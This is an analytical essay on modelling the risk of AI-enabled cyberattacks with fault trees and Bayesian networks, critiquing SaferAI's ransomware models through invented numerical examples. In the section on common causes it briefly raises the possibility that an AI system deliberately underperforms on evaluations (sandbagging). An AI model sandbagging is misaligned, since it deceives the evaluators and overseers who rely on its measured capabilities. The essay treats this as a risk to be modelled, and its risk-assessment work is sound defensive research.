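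ATT&CK has a separate tactic for avoiding detection, called defence evasion. Murray and colleagues leave it out of some of their models, or set it to 100%, because their estimates for other tactics already reflect how well the attackers avoid detection. Both choices leave the product unchanged. In the example above, adding defence evasion as a fourth step at 0.7 would reduce the product to 0.24. Leaving it out avoids counting evasion twice, but the remaining steps may still overlap with one another.

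The ransomware model may count backups more than once. Murray and colleagues take isolated backups into account when they estimate how easily attackers spread through the network. Their simulated experts then name offline backups as an obstacle to deploying the ransomware, and mention backups again as a reason why victims refuse to pay. Offline backups belong in the payment step, because they mainly reduce the victim's need to pay and don't stop attackers from encrypting the working files. The size of the distortion depends on how much each estimate allows for backups, which can't be determined from the written reasons.

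#### Preparation

Attackers choose and study their targets, which ATT&CK calls reconnaissance, and acquire tools and infrastructure, which it calls resource development. Both are clearly necessary, but an analyst can easily charge for them in two terms of the risk equation. Suppose that a group plans 100 attacks a year, completes its preparations for 80, and succeeds in a tenth of those it starts (invented figures). It has eight successes a year:

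100 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 8, or equally 80 × 0.1 = 8

An analyst who counts 80 attempts and also includes a preparation step at 0.8 gets 6.4. Setting both tactics to 100%, as in the ransomware model, avoids this double counting. A complete failure to prepare then lowers the number of attempts, while the quality of preparation affects the success of later steps.

The split also depends on where an attempt starts. One of the nine models concerns an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into companies and sells the access to others. The broker sends hundreds or thousands of phishing e-mails per campaign, and an attack on a particular target can begin once somebody clicks. If the analyst counts attempts from the click, the proportion of people who click should be used to estimate the number of attempts. Including "the victim clicks" as a step in the tree would then count that proportion twice.

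#### Statistics that include another stage

Published statistics often cover more than one step. For example, suppose that attackers get into 40% of the companies they try and encrypt files in half of those (again invented). A survey would show that 20% of attempts end in encryption. An analyst who enters that 20% as the encryption step gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, when the correct answer is 0.20. The encryption step should instead be 50%, the proportion of attacks that succeed at this step *among those that reach it*.

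Using the wrong denominator can also make an attack look too easy. Murray and colleagues cite a news report headed "44% of ransomware attacks stopped during lateral movement". If this means 44% of all attacks, and defenders had already stopped another 30% (an invented figure), then 70 of every 100 attacks reached lateral movement and 44 of those failed there. The failure rate for the step would be 63%, not 44%.

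Double counting can also affect the estimated number of attackers. Murray and colleagues estimate that roughly ten ransomware groups break in through weaknesses in internet-facing systems. They multiply a total of 32 groups by 29%, the share of initial break-ins that start this way. That share covers only successful break-ins, so it already reflects how well the method works compared with others, but the model then applies a 60% success rate to the break-in. In an invented case where this method worked twice as often as the alternatives, it would account for only about 17% of attempts, and the same calculation would give five or six groups.

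#### One event on several branches

A step that appears on more than one branch is still a single event. In the virus example, combining the two routes with the OR formula gave 0.47 instead of 0.42, because both routes contain the execution step. Under an AND gate, counting a shared step twice makes the result too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief needs a stolen pass to enter a building and then has to open two safes. The probability of getting the pass is 0.5, and the probabilities of then opening the safes are 0.6 and 0.4, independently. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, but an analyst who works out each safe separately gets 0.30 and 0.20, and multiplying these gives 0.06 because it includes the probability of getting the pass twice. The methodology paper gives the correct procedure, which is to calculate the shared step directly instead of combining the totals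 for each route.

Separate trees can also overlap. The access broker does little direct damage, so Murray and colleagues include the cost of later ransomware attacks made with the stolen passwords. If an analyst also modeled ransomware groups that buy passwords and summed the results, the total would include the same losses twice. Murray and colleagues suggest chaining models in future, so that the output of the broker's model becomes an input to the model of the later attack.

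### Crediting one advantage of AI twice, or not at all

Double counting can also inflate the effect of AI. Suppose that a group makes 100 attempts a year and succeeds in 10% of them, and that AI saves enough work for 50 more attempts of the same quality (invented figures). The number of successes rises from 10 to 15. If the expert who estimates the probability of success also raises it by half, on the grounds that the group can now try more often, the result is

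150 × 0.15 = 22.5

The extra seven or eight successes come from double counting. An AI system might improve both terms, for example by speeding up the work and finding better ways in, but the expert then needs a separate reason for each increase. Planning is likely to cause confusion because it could affect several terms. The cyber report notes that AI help with strategy could increase both the number of capable attackers and the number of attacks they complete, and good planning would presumably raise the chance of success too.

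Setting a step to 100% creates the opposite risk, that the model leaves out a benefit of AI. AI can improve reconnaissance, for example by finding more vulnerable targets, but a probability of 100% cannot rise to reflect this. Murray and colleagues therefore say that the benefit should appear in other steps. Better preparation might produce malware that antivirus software is less likely to catch, which would raise the probability for execution. The model captures this benefit only if the experts know to include it there.

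A similar gap arises from the decision not to re-estimate steps with a baseline of 85% or more. For any one of these steps the omission matters little, because raising 85% to 100% makes the attack only 1.18 times as likely to succeed. The ransomware model has four such steps, however, and together they have a probability of

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.585

If an AI system made all four steps certain, the attack would be about 1.7 times as likely to succeed. This is an extreme case, but the increase is as large as the total estimated across the other five steps for the AI of October 2025.

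### Missing steps and missing routes

An analyst worried about double counting may remove too many steps. The ransomware model leaves out three tactics, including defence evasion, as inessential or already covered, and these two reasons need different checks. A step is inessential if an attack can succeed without it. To check that a necessary step is already covered, the analyst can suppose the step is impossible and see whether any of the remaining estimates would fall to zero. If none would, the tree doesn't cover the step.

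Defence evasion fits most naturally in the execution step, where Murray and colleagues considered detection tools. But suppose an expert thought only about the moment the malicious code starts, and not about the following days, when the attackers have to remain unnoticed. If the attackers remain unnoticed with probability 0.8 (an invented figure), the baseline should be 5.1% instead of 6.4%. Leaving out a necessary step always makes the result too high, by a factor of one divided by that step's probability.

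Missing routes make the result too low. In the virus example from earlier, an e-mail attachment and a USB stick gave a 0.70 chance of delivery. A third way in, with an independent success probability of 0.2 (also invented), would raise this to

1 − (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.76

Omitting a route matters most when the listed routes rarely work. If the first two routes together had given a probability of only 0.10, adding the third would have raised it to 0.28.

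The tactic-level models are less vulnerable to this than a detailed attack tree would be, because an expert asked whether attackers get into a network can consider every method. But the ransomware model's scenario covers only groups that break in through a weakness in an internet-facing system. In the survey that Murray and colleagues use, such weaknesses caused 29% of incidents at companies with 100 to 250 employees, and compromised passwords caused 30%. A group that fails to exploit a weakness could then try a password, but the model counts that attack as a failure at the first step.

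### Formal checks

*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) gives precise conditions for a correct tree. It represents the system under attack as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. An attack is a path through these states, and a goal corresponds to the set of paths that achieve it. The analyst can then compare the paths that achieve a goal with the paths that complete the steps drawn below it.

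The analyst first checks Admissibility, or whether the tree makes sense for this system at all. At a minimum, each part of the tree must satisfy a property called Meet, which requires the steps to make sense as a way of reaching the goal in this system. A stronger property, Match, requires that every path that completes the steps achieves the goal, and that every path that achieves the goal completes the steps. For an AND gate, this means the steps are jointly sufficient and necessary for the goal.

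Suppose the goal is to get into a house, and the steps are to pick the lock and open the door. These steps make sense, so they satisfy Meet. But if a window is also open, they don't satisfy Match, because somebody could get in without touching the lock.

Following the rules for drawing a tree does not guarantee even the weaker property. *Attack Trees in Isabelle* (2018) formalises attack trees in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Its rules for refining an attack into smaller ones concern only the form of the tree. The attack at the top may be possible when its breakdown is impossible, or the reverse, so the paper adds a separate proof theory to establish what a tree means.

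These methods suit a particular system that somebody has described completely, and they can't find a route that the description omits. Murray and colleagues' trees also average over many different networks, so there is no single system to check them against. An analyst can still check a tree informally by following past attacks through it. If an attack succeeded without completing one of the steps under an AND gate, or by a route that no branch describes, the tree needs changing.

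### The leak term

A *leak term* is a probability reserved for routes to success that the tree does not show. For an OR gate with independent inputs, a leak of λ changes the formula to

P = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

In an invented example, if the known routes have a combined probability of 0.05 and the leak is 0.02, the total is about 0.069, more than a third higher than without the leak. If the known routes had a combined probability of 0.50, the same leak would raise the total only to 0.51. An AND gate can also have a leak, for cases in which the attack succeeds even though one of the listed steps failed, such as a burglary that succeeds with the alarm still on.

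In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that a model would normally include a leak term. They set it to zero for both gates to keep this initial work simple, and say they do not claim to have included every path to success. Zero is the lowest possible estimate for the unlisted paths, though the choice is understandable because those paths are hard to quantify.

An analyst can use past attacks to choose a better number. Suppose the analyst collects successful attacks that fit the scenario, and the tree fails to describe one in five (an invented figure). If the estimates for the known routes are right, they represent four fifths of the total, so a calculated probability of 6.4% should become 6.4% ÷ 0.8 = 8%. However, the analyst should not add a leak at a step where the estimate already covers unlisted methods, such as an expert's estimate of the chance of getting in by any means,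 because that would count those methods twice.

Past attacks are less informative about routes that only AI makes practical. If the leak grows with AI, setting it to zero both with and without AI understates the uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the probability of the known routes from 0.05 to 0.08, and the leak from 0.01 to 0.04. If we count only the known routes, AI makes the attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed. The total including the leak rises from about 0.06 to 0.117, which makes success almost twice as likely.

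### Are the results lower bounds?

Analysts omit whole scenarios as well as leaving gaps inside a tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. It argues that if the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of the possible risks, the results may systematically underestimate the total. Many current methods may therefore, in effect, give lower bounds. There is no objective standard for how many scenarios are enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attack types, and it is harder to assess for risks with no precedent, such as losing control of an AI system.

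Murray and two other members of the team that wrote SaferAI's cyber report co-wrote the paper, so it is better evidence that the modellers recognise the limitation than that independent critics have measured it.

Incomplete coverage is a good reason to expect the published totals to be too low, but it doesn't guarantee that they are lower bounds. The sum over a subset of the possible scenarios is a lower bound only if the estimates for those scenarios are not too high and the scenarios do not overlap. Omitting a necessary step, or counting an advantage of AI twice, could push the total above the true value even though other attacks were not modelled.

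Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds adequate for identifying the most important routes or comparing safeguards. They consider them less suitable for setting risk thresholds or showing that a system is safe, because decision-makers then need an upper bound or a worst case. If a regulator limited expected harm to $500 million a year (an invented figure), a reliable lower bound of $600 million would show that a system exceeds the limit, but a lower bound of $400 million would not show that it complies.

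## What happens when the steps depend on one another?

The arithmetic of a fault tree is simple when the steps are independent, but the steps of an attack rarely are. Sometimes the outcome of one step determines what the attackers have to do next. Often a single factor, such as the attackers' skill, makes several steps easier or harder at once. These problems need different remedies, and a shared factor is easier to miss because it doesn't appear in the diagram.

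### An outcome that changes the path

Suppose that a burglar first looks for a spare key and finds one 30% of the time. With the key, the burglary succeeds with probability 0.8. Without it, the burglar has to force a window and succeeds with probability 0.2 (all invented figures). The overall probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.38

A fault tree can show this as two branches, one with the key and one without. But the usual OR formula gives 0.35, which is too low, because it subtracts a probability that both branches succeed, and they can't both succeed in the same burglary.

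Because Murray and colleagues advise against steps that determine the path, an expert using their method would give a single estimate that covers both cases. This keeps the tree small, since each such step can double the number of paths, and ten of them could produce 1,024. But the expert has to average the two cases mentally, and the tree can't show the effect of a tool that changes how often each path occurs. If a tool let the burglar find the key 60% of the time, the probability of success would rise to 0.56, even though neither path had become easier.

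### A cause that several steps share

Avoiding branches does not remove *common causes*, which are factors that move the probabilities of several steps together. Attackers good enough to break into a network are probably better than average at the later steps too, and a company that neglects one defence may well neglect others. AI capability is also a common cause. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that an AI system with valuable capabilities for creating malware is likely to have valuable capabilities for evading detection too.

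An invented example shows how large the error can be. An attack has five steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average for every step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

But skilled attackers complete all five steps with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while unskilled ones almost never do. The true figure is

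(0.5 × 0.9⁵) + (0.5 × 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.30

The simple product of the five averages is more than nine times too low, even though each average is exactly right. Each average covers the full mix of attackers, but nearly all of those who reach the later steps are skilled.

Under an OR gate the error reverses. Suppose that the same attackers have three alternative ways to reach a goal and can try them all. If the alternatives were independent, the probability that at least one works would be 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. In truth, it is

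0.5 × (1 − 0.1³) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 0.635

because an unskilled attacker who fails at one alternative will probably fail at the others. In a tree with both kinds of gate, the direction of the error is hard to predict. If the attack requires one of these three alternatives and then one further step, the two errors nearly cancel: assuming independence gives 0.44, and the true figure is 0.46.

For two required steps, the correction is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together:

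P(both succeed) = (average of p₁ × average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

In the example this is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The covariance can also be negative, which makes the simple product too high. For instance, a company that spends most of its security budget on keeping intruders out may have little left for stopping those who get in.

The error shrinks quickly as attackers become more alike. If the two groups succeeded at each step with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the true probability of completing all five steps would be 0.044, compared with 0.031 for the simple product. This is a good reason to fix the type of attacker and target before estimating anything, as the SaferAI scenarios do. Some variation would remain, because even companies of similar size with "basic" security differ a great deal.

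A common cause can also distort estimates of uplift. Suppose AI makes half of the unskilled attackers as good as the skilled ones, so that three quarters of all attackers are now skilled. The average for each step rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the simple product increases more than fivefold, from 0.03 to 0.17. The true probability increases only by half, from 0.30 to 0.44. An analyst who ignored the common cause would underestimate the true probability but greatly exaggerate the relative effect of AI.

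### Conditioning on earlier success

The chain rule gives the right answer if each estimate refers only to attackers who have completed all the earlier steps. In the five-step example, those attackers become more skilled on average at every stage:

| Step | Share of remaining attackers who are skilled | Probability that they succeed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 |
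| 3 | 98.8% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 0.90 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.30, the true figure. This remedy needs no more estimates than the simple product, and nobody has to identify the common cause. But the questions are harder, because the expert has to picture attackers who completed the earlier steps instead of typical ones. An expert who answers 0.5 every time will repeat the original error.

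Published statistics can cause the same error. In the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues based the 50% baseline for execution partly on the share of companies with advanced detection tools. The relevant share is the one among companies that attackers have already broken into, which are probably less well defended than average. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers get into 80% of companies without the tools and 40% of companies with them. If the two groups are the same size, this matches the model's average of 60%, and only a third of the companies that attackers enter have the tools. Suppose also that the tools always stop the attack and nothing else does. The execution step should then be 67%, which would raise the baseline for the whole attack from 6.4% to 8.5%.

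Under an OR gate, the probability of each alternative should instead be conditional on the earlier alternatives having *failed*. With the figures above, this gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89) ≈ 0.635, which is the correct probability. In the cyber report, however, Murray and colleagues use the OR formula for independent events. Their conditioning therefore accounts for dependence at the AND gates but not at the OR gates, where the estimate will be too high if the same attackers tend to fail at every alternative.

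### Is the previous step enough?

Murray and colleagues don't ask experts to condition on all the earlier steps. They ask for the probability of each tactic given success at the previous tactic and the AI system's benchmark score. They argue that this makes no difference to the overall probability of success because every tactic is necessary. Leaving the benchmark score aside, for three steps they replace

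P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁ and s₂)

with

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂)

The fact that every step is necessary does not justify this replacement. It means that the attack fails if any step fails, but it doesn't determine how much success at step 1 tells us about step 3. The replacement is valid if "success at step 2" means that step 1 also succeeded, because knowing that step 2 succeeded is then the same as knowing that both did. For example, an intruder who has moved between machines inside a network must already have got in. The replacement is also valid if, once we know that step 2 succeeded, step 1 tells us nothing more about step 3.

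Neither condition holds in the following invented case. A registry accepts a forged deed only if the signature is convincing, the clerk doesn't telephone to check, and the seal is convincing. Half of all forgers are skilled and produce a convincing signature with probability 0.9 and a convincing seal with probability 0.9. For the others, both probabilities are 0.1. The clerk omits the call half the time, whoever the forger is. All three steps are necessary, but the clerk's omission neither implies a good signature nor reveals anything about the forger's skill. Conditioning on the previous step alone gives

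0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The true probability is

0.5 × [(0.5 × 0.9²) + (0.5 × 0.1²)] = 0.205

so the shortcut gives a result nearly 40% too low. If the analyst instead lists the signature first, then the seal, then the clerk, the shortcut gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.205, which is correct. The full chain rule gives the same answer in any order. The order therefore matters for the shortcut, although Murray and colleagues say that it need not match the order of events in the attack.

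The effect on the published estimates is probably smaller than in this example. Many later tactics presuppose earlier ones, and an expert who reads that the attackers have succeeded at one stage will probably assume that everything before it went well. The methodology paper also describes the estimates as conditional on the success of previous steps, in the plural. But some tactics do not presuppose all those listed before them. For example, attackers could collect some files without administrator rights. An analyst can easily avoid this problem by stating in each question that all the earlier steps succeeded. Even the shortcut is much better than no conditioning. In the five-step example, it gives 0.23, while the true probability is 0.30 and the simple product is 0.03.

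Murray and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of conditioning in this way. The model can't be used to estimate probabilities for other combinations of steps. For example, a defender who discovers that intruders have stolen data might want to know how likely they are to encrypt the files next. The model gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, but it doesn't contain enough information to calculate this one.

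Conditioning on success also ignores how a step succeeded. In an example from Murray and colleagues, attackers get in but leave identifiable information behind, which could make it harder to evade the defences later. Their model can only mark the break-in as a success, so the estimate for evasion has to average over break-ins that leave such information and break-ins that don't.

### Adding the common cause to the model

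To see the effect of a common cause, an analyst has to represent it explicitly. Murray and colleagues do this for AI capability with the benchmark score. When experts estimate every step for an AI system with the same score, capability varies much less, which removes one reason for the steps' probabilities to rise and fall together. Other common causes remain, because attackers who use the same system differ in skill and their targets differ in how well they defend themselves.

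The score is only a partial measure of capability, and adding a second score would require many more estimates from experts. In the ransomware model, each expert estimates ten factors at five capability levels, which makes 50 estimates. Conditioning every factor on each combination of five levels from two benchmarks would require 250.

An inaccurate score also creates a common cause. If evaluators fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), every estimate that depends on the score is too low, in every scenario. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an underestimate would matter more than any other parameter if they modelled it, but they leave this kind of common-cause analysis to future work.

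#### A common parent node

A Bayesian network can include attacker skill as a node of its own, with an arrow to each step that it affects. The skill node is then a common *parent* of those steps. If skill has levels k, and the steps are independent among attackers of the same skill, the probability of success is

P(s) = sum over k of P(k) × P(s₁ | k) × P(s₂ | k) × … × P(sₙ | k)

This is the calculation that gave 0.30. It is the same as running the tree once for each skill level and averaging the results, instead of averaging the inputs first and running the tree once.

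For five steps and two levels of attacker skill, the analyst needs eleven estimates instead of five: two probabilities for each step, and the share of attackers who are skilled. Each further cause multiplies the estimates needed per step, so if skill, quality of defence and AI capability each have two levels, every step needs eight. The analyst also has to estimate how common each level is, but Murray and colleagues had trouble even counting the ransomware groups.

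The methodology paper is inconsistent about whether the cyber models include common parent nodes. One passage says the team decided against more advanced methods, including common parents, for simplicity, while another says the team adds common parents to handle shared causes such as attacker skill. In the structure the cyber report describes, the benchmark scores are the common parents, so differences in skill within a scenario seem to enter the model only through the experts' conditional estimates.

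#### Copulas

If the steps seem to move together but nobody can identify the cause, Murray and colleagues suggest a *copula*. This is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint distribution without changing any of them individually. In one common version, each step has a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and the step succeeds if its score exceeds a threshold. The threshold matches the step's probability, and the correlation between the scores controls how strongly the steps move together. For five steps at 0.5 each, with the same correlation between every pair:

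- a correlation of 0 gives 0.03 for all five
- a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.17
- a correlation of 1 gives 0.50

A copula can represent the dependence with one extra number, but the result is very sensitive to that number. Few experts would have a firm view on whether the correlation between hidden scores is 0.3 or 0.6. A copula also doesn't represent the reason for the dependence, so it can't show what would happen if a safeguard removed it. The SaferAI team didn't use copulas in the cyber models.

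#### Common-cause factors in nuclear safety

Reactor analysts can allow for identical backup parts failing together by using a beta factor, written β. This is the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause disabling all the identical parts at once. For two pumps that each fail with probability Q,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β) × Q]²

In the earlier water-supply example, each pump had a failure probability of Q = 0.05, so the probability that two independent pumps both fail was 0.0025. If one failure in ten is shared (β = 0.1, also invented), the probability becomes 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, almost three times as high. Shared failures contribute 0.005 of that, so even a small shared fraction can account for most of the risk in a system with backups.

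Analysts can estimate β for pumps from operating records, but there is no comparable record of attack steps succeeding together. Attack steps also differ from one another, so a single fraction for all of them would be hard to justify. The idea fits best when one event completes several steps at once, as when an intruder obtains an administrator's password that gives both entry and control. In that case the analyst can draw the shared event as a separate step.

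### How much dependence is worth modelling?

In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue for restraint because the number of pairs of parameters grows much faster than the number of parameters. A model with n parameters has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so a model with five parameters has 10 and a model with ten has 45. Most current models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues describe as rarely justified. But modelling the dependences well takes a lot of work, and it may introduce new parameters so uncertain that the exercise is no longer useful.

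An analyst who only wants the probability of the top event needs fewer numbers than the count of pairs suggests. For ten required steps, the chain rule uses only ten conditional probabilities. A model with a common parent at two levels uses 21 numbers, compared with 55 for ten probabilities and 45 correlations. Pairwise correlations also may not be enough to determine the probability that all the steps succeed. In two fair coin tosses, for example, the events "the first lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the two match" are independent in every pair, but all three occur together with probability 1/4, not the 1/8 that full independence would give.

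The objection about uncertain parameters is more serious. If the correlation in the copula example is unknown but not negative, the result could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.50. An analyst who assumes independence sets the correlation to zero and reports only the lowest result in that range, but the uncertainty remains. A reasonable compromise is to calculate the tree under two or three plausible assumptions about the strongest common cause and publish all the results. If they barely differ, the extra detail isn't worth the effort.

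#### Experts who are wrong in the same direction

Estimates can also depend on one another because the same person made them. An expert who thinks attackers are very capable will tend to give high figures for every step. To preserve this pattern, Murray and colleagues take all the values in each simulation run from a single expert. Suppose, for illustration, that one expert gives 0.8 for each of five steps and another gives 0.4. Choosing an expert at random for each step would give an average result of 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08. Using one expert for all five steps in each run gives (0.8⁵ + 0.4⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.17, which preserves the disagreement between the two experts. This method doesn't account for an error that all the experts share.

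#### Success and the number of attackers

Dependence also affects the other terms of the risk equation. If an attack becomes more likely to succeed, more people may want to try it. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the covariance between the probability of success and the number of attackers. Suppose that two situations are equally likely. In one, 10 groups each make one attempt with a success probability of 0.05, and in the other, 30 groups each make one attempt with a probability of 0.15 (all invented). Multiplying the averages gives 20 × 0.10 = 2 successes, but the true expected number is

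(0.5 × 10 × 0.05) + (0.5 × 30 × 0.15) = 2.5

The models capture part of this link because experts estimate the number of attempts and the probability of success for the same level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also ask the experts to consider whether AI would attract less sophisticated attackers. But these newcomers may be less competent than the existing groups, which would lower the average probability of success as the number of attempts rises. The missing covariance could therefore be positive or negative.

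### Bayesian networks as the main alternative

An analyst could represent the dependences directly in a network instead of adding a few corrections to a tree. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose this approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley. They want developers and governments to define intolerable risk with probabilities instead of phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and argue that a Bayesian network suits this better than a fault tree.

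Each node in the network is a variable with two or more states. A node for the quality of AI-generated attack material, for example, could have an "expert-level" state and others for lower quality. Nodes without parents have starting probabilities, and every other node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of its parents' states. When evidence arrives about one node, an algorithm updates the probabilities of the others. In the five-step example, the probability that an attacker is skilled is 0.5 before the attack. After a success at step 1 it rises to 0.9, so the probability of success at step 2 becomes (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82. These figures match the earlier table, but the network calculates them without an expert having to imagine the surviving attackers.

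The same updating works backwards, from an observed outcome to its likely causes. An analyst can also change one variable at a time to see which capability or defence affects the result most. Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert judgement with data by counting an expert's estimate as a certain number of observations. To use invented figures, if an estimate of 0.6 counts as ten observed attacks, six of them successful, and two of the next ten real attacks succeed, the updated probability is (6 + 2) / 20 = 0.4.

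Jackson and colleagues criticise fault trees for having a static structure that is hard to update. The criticism is fair if it means that evidence about one step doesn't automatically change the estimates for others, but an analyst can recalculate a tree whenever an estimate changes. Their objection that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical datasets is weaker, because Murray and colleagues ran their simulations with ranges from human and simulated experts. Murray and colleagues' models also place a tree inside a Bayesian network, so in practice an analyst chooses how many dependencies to add to the tree.

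Each parent added to a node multiplies the number of combinations of states that need probabilities. A node with six parents needs probabilities for 64 combinations if each parent has two states, and for 729 if each has three. As the workshop paper notes, all these probabilities need well-calibrated estimates, in a field with few historical data. Jackson and colleagues list handling scarce data among the advantages of Bayesian networks, but concede that there may not be enough data for a complex network to support meaningful decisions about thresholds. They expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer fairly narrow questions. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attacks that lead to better defences, which in turn change the attacks.

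Analysts have to review the structure of even a small network regularly, because new attack methods can make its arrows wrong as well as its probabilities. Some of the data may also be biased, since security companies can have a commercial reason to overstate a threat.

Validation is the hardest part. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the structure matches established descriptions of attacks, whether its outputs match the results of tests in which experts try to misuse an AI system, and whether it would have predicted later incidents. These checks can expose a badly built network. But to confirm a probability of 5%, an analyst would need records of many comparable attempts, including failures, and analysts build these models because they lack such records.

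## When should a step be split, and when should splitting stop?

An analyst can split almost any attack step further. "Gets into the network" could become "finds a weakness" and "exploits it", and each of those could become several more. SaferAI's pilot study used one step for everything from moving through a network to sending data out of it, while the later ransomware model split the same activities into four steps. The depth of the tree affects how well experts can estimate the steps, what the analyst can learn about AI's contribution, and how much work the estimates take.

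### The SaferAI rule

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate each part and the parts together capture every distinct way AI could affect the step. But they leave a step whole if choosing which parts to model would introduce more error than letting experts consider all the possible routes at once. This typically happens when there are data on the outcome of the step but not on how it came about.

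Suppose records show that burglars get into 30% of the houses they try, but not how they get in. An analyst who splits this step into entry by door and entry by window has to guess both probabilities, and will miss the burglars who came in through the garage, even though the 30% includes them.

The two conditions don't always lead to the same tree. An expert may find it easy to estimate how often attackers get into a network, but that single number combines two effects of AI, more persuasive e-mails to employees and faster discovery of software flaws. The second condition therefore requires a split even though the first is met. If there are no data on the separate routes, the exception applies and the expert has to weigh both effects mentally.

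An analyst can't apply the exception literally, because comparing the two errors would require knowing the true probability. In practice, the analyst has to find the level at which evidence exists and stop splitting there.

### What finer detail gains and loses

Murray and colleagues give several reasons for splitting a step. A smaller step is more self-contained, so an expert has fewer things to consider at once. A more detailed tree also shows which steps are critical, where a safeguard would help most, and where further research would most reduce the uncertainty. Benchmarks usually test narrow capabilities, so a narrow step is easier to match to a benchmark.

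There are also reasons not to split a step. Experts can often estimate a broad outcome from what they know of past cases, without listing the routes that led to it. An analyst who lists the routes will miss some. Experts may also picture different methods when they estimate the parts, so their combined answers may describe an attack that nobody would carry out.

An invented example shows how this last problem distorts the result. Two experts estimate a step with two parts. One imagines a quick, crude method and gives 0.9 for the first part and 0.2 for the second. The other imagines a slow, careful method and gives 0.2 and 0.9. Both believe that the whole step succeeds with probability 0.18. But an analyst who averages their answers for each part gets

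0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30

which is about two thirds higher than either expert believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the values in a simulation run from one expert, provided that each expert has the same method in mind throughout.

The case against splitting is strongest for common attacks, where an expert may have seen dozens of outcomes. It is much weaker for an attack that nobody has attempted, because experts have no past outcomes to draw on. Splitting also helps people choose between safeguards, because they need to see the separate steps even if the overall probability becomes slightly less reliable. Experiments on decomposition have tested whether splitting makes estimates more accurate.

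### When is a step estimable?

Murray and colleagues leave it to the modeller to judge whether an expert can estimate a step. The five checks below are not part of their method, but a suggestion for making that judgement more consistent:

1. Does the question have only one reading?
2. Do the experts picture the same event?
3. Is there a base rate or a comparable case?
4. Does any evidence about AI bear on the step?
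5. Can the expert defend a range?

If a step fails the first check, the analyst should reword the question before considering a split. For example, "Do the attackers avoid detection?" could refer to the moment of the break-in or to the whole attack. Strange answers can be a sign that a question is unclear. Murray and colleagues report that in the ransomware study, one expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure about a third of it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. The questions may have been clear, but asking both experts to restate them would be worthwhile.

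For the second check, the analyst can ask each expert to describe the event in a sentence before estimating its probability. If the experts imagine different methods, that matters a great deal when the step is one part of a method, but not when the step is a broad outcome and they agree on what counts as success.

The third check often determines where to stop splitting. If records exist for a step but not for its parts, the step should usually stay whole. A comparable case can be enough when there is no base rate, but the expert should be able to explain why it is comparable.

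The fourth check is whether a benchmark supports the estimate with AI, since a step can have an excellent baseline but no relevant benchmark. If a step mixes two activities and a benchmark covers only one, splitting isolates the part with evidence. If no benchmark covers either, splitting produces two unanswerable questions instead of one. Murray and colleagues suggest that a benchmark may be the wrong one if experts expect little uplift even from an AI system that solves its hardest tasks. Another possible explanation is that AI doesn't help with that step.

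For the fifth check, the reasons for a range matter more than its width. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as one would expect if they took the disagreement into account. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The group's average may be wrong, so the correlation doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that some experts' ranges are a poor guide to how uncertain they should be.

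A wide range alone isn't a reason to split a step. The baseline for initial access in the ransomware model, for example, runs from 25% to 90%. If the range is wide because some companies defend themselves far better than others, narrowing the target type would help more than adding steps. If it is wide because data are scarce, the smaller steps will probably have wide ranges too.

### From tactics to techniques

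In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues use four more specific rules to decide whether to split an ATT&CK tactic into techniques.

The first rule, *AI relevance*, is to split a tactic when evaluators would measure AI's capabilities differently for different techniques. For example, writing a deceptive e-mail and exploiting a software flaw both give access to a network, but evaluators would learn little about an AI's ability to do one by testing it on the other.

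The second is to include *core techniques only*, meaning those essential to the scenario. This applies the necessity test one level down. No single technique is strictly necessary under an OR gate, so "essential" presumably means that the scenario would be unrealistic without that technique.

The third rule is that a split must *support good estimation*. If it is very uncertain how an attacker would proceed, the step stays at the level of the tactic to avoid speculative detail.

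The fourth, called *potential bottleneck*, is to leave a tactic whole if it nearly always succeeds, because splitting it would complicate the model without changing the result much.

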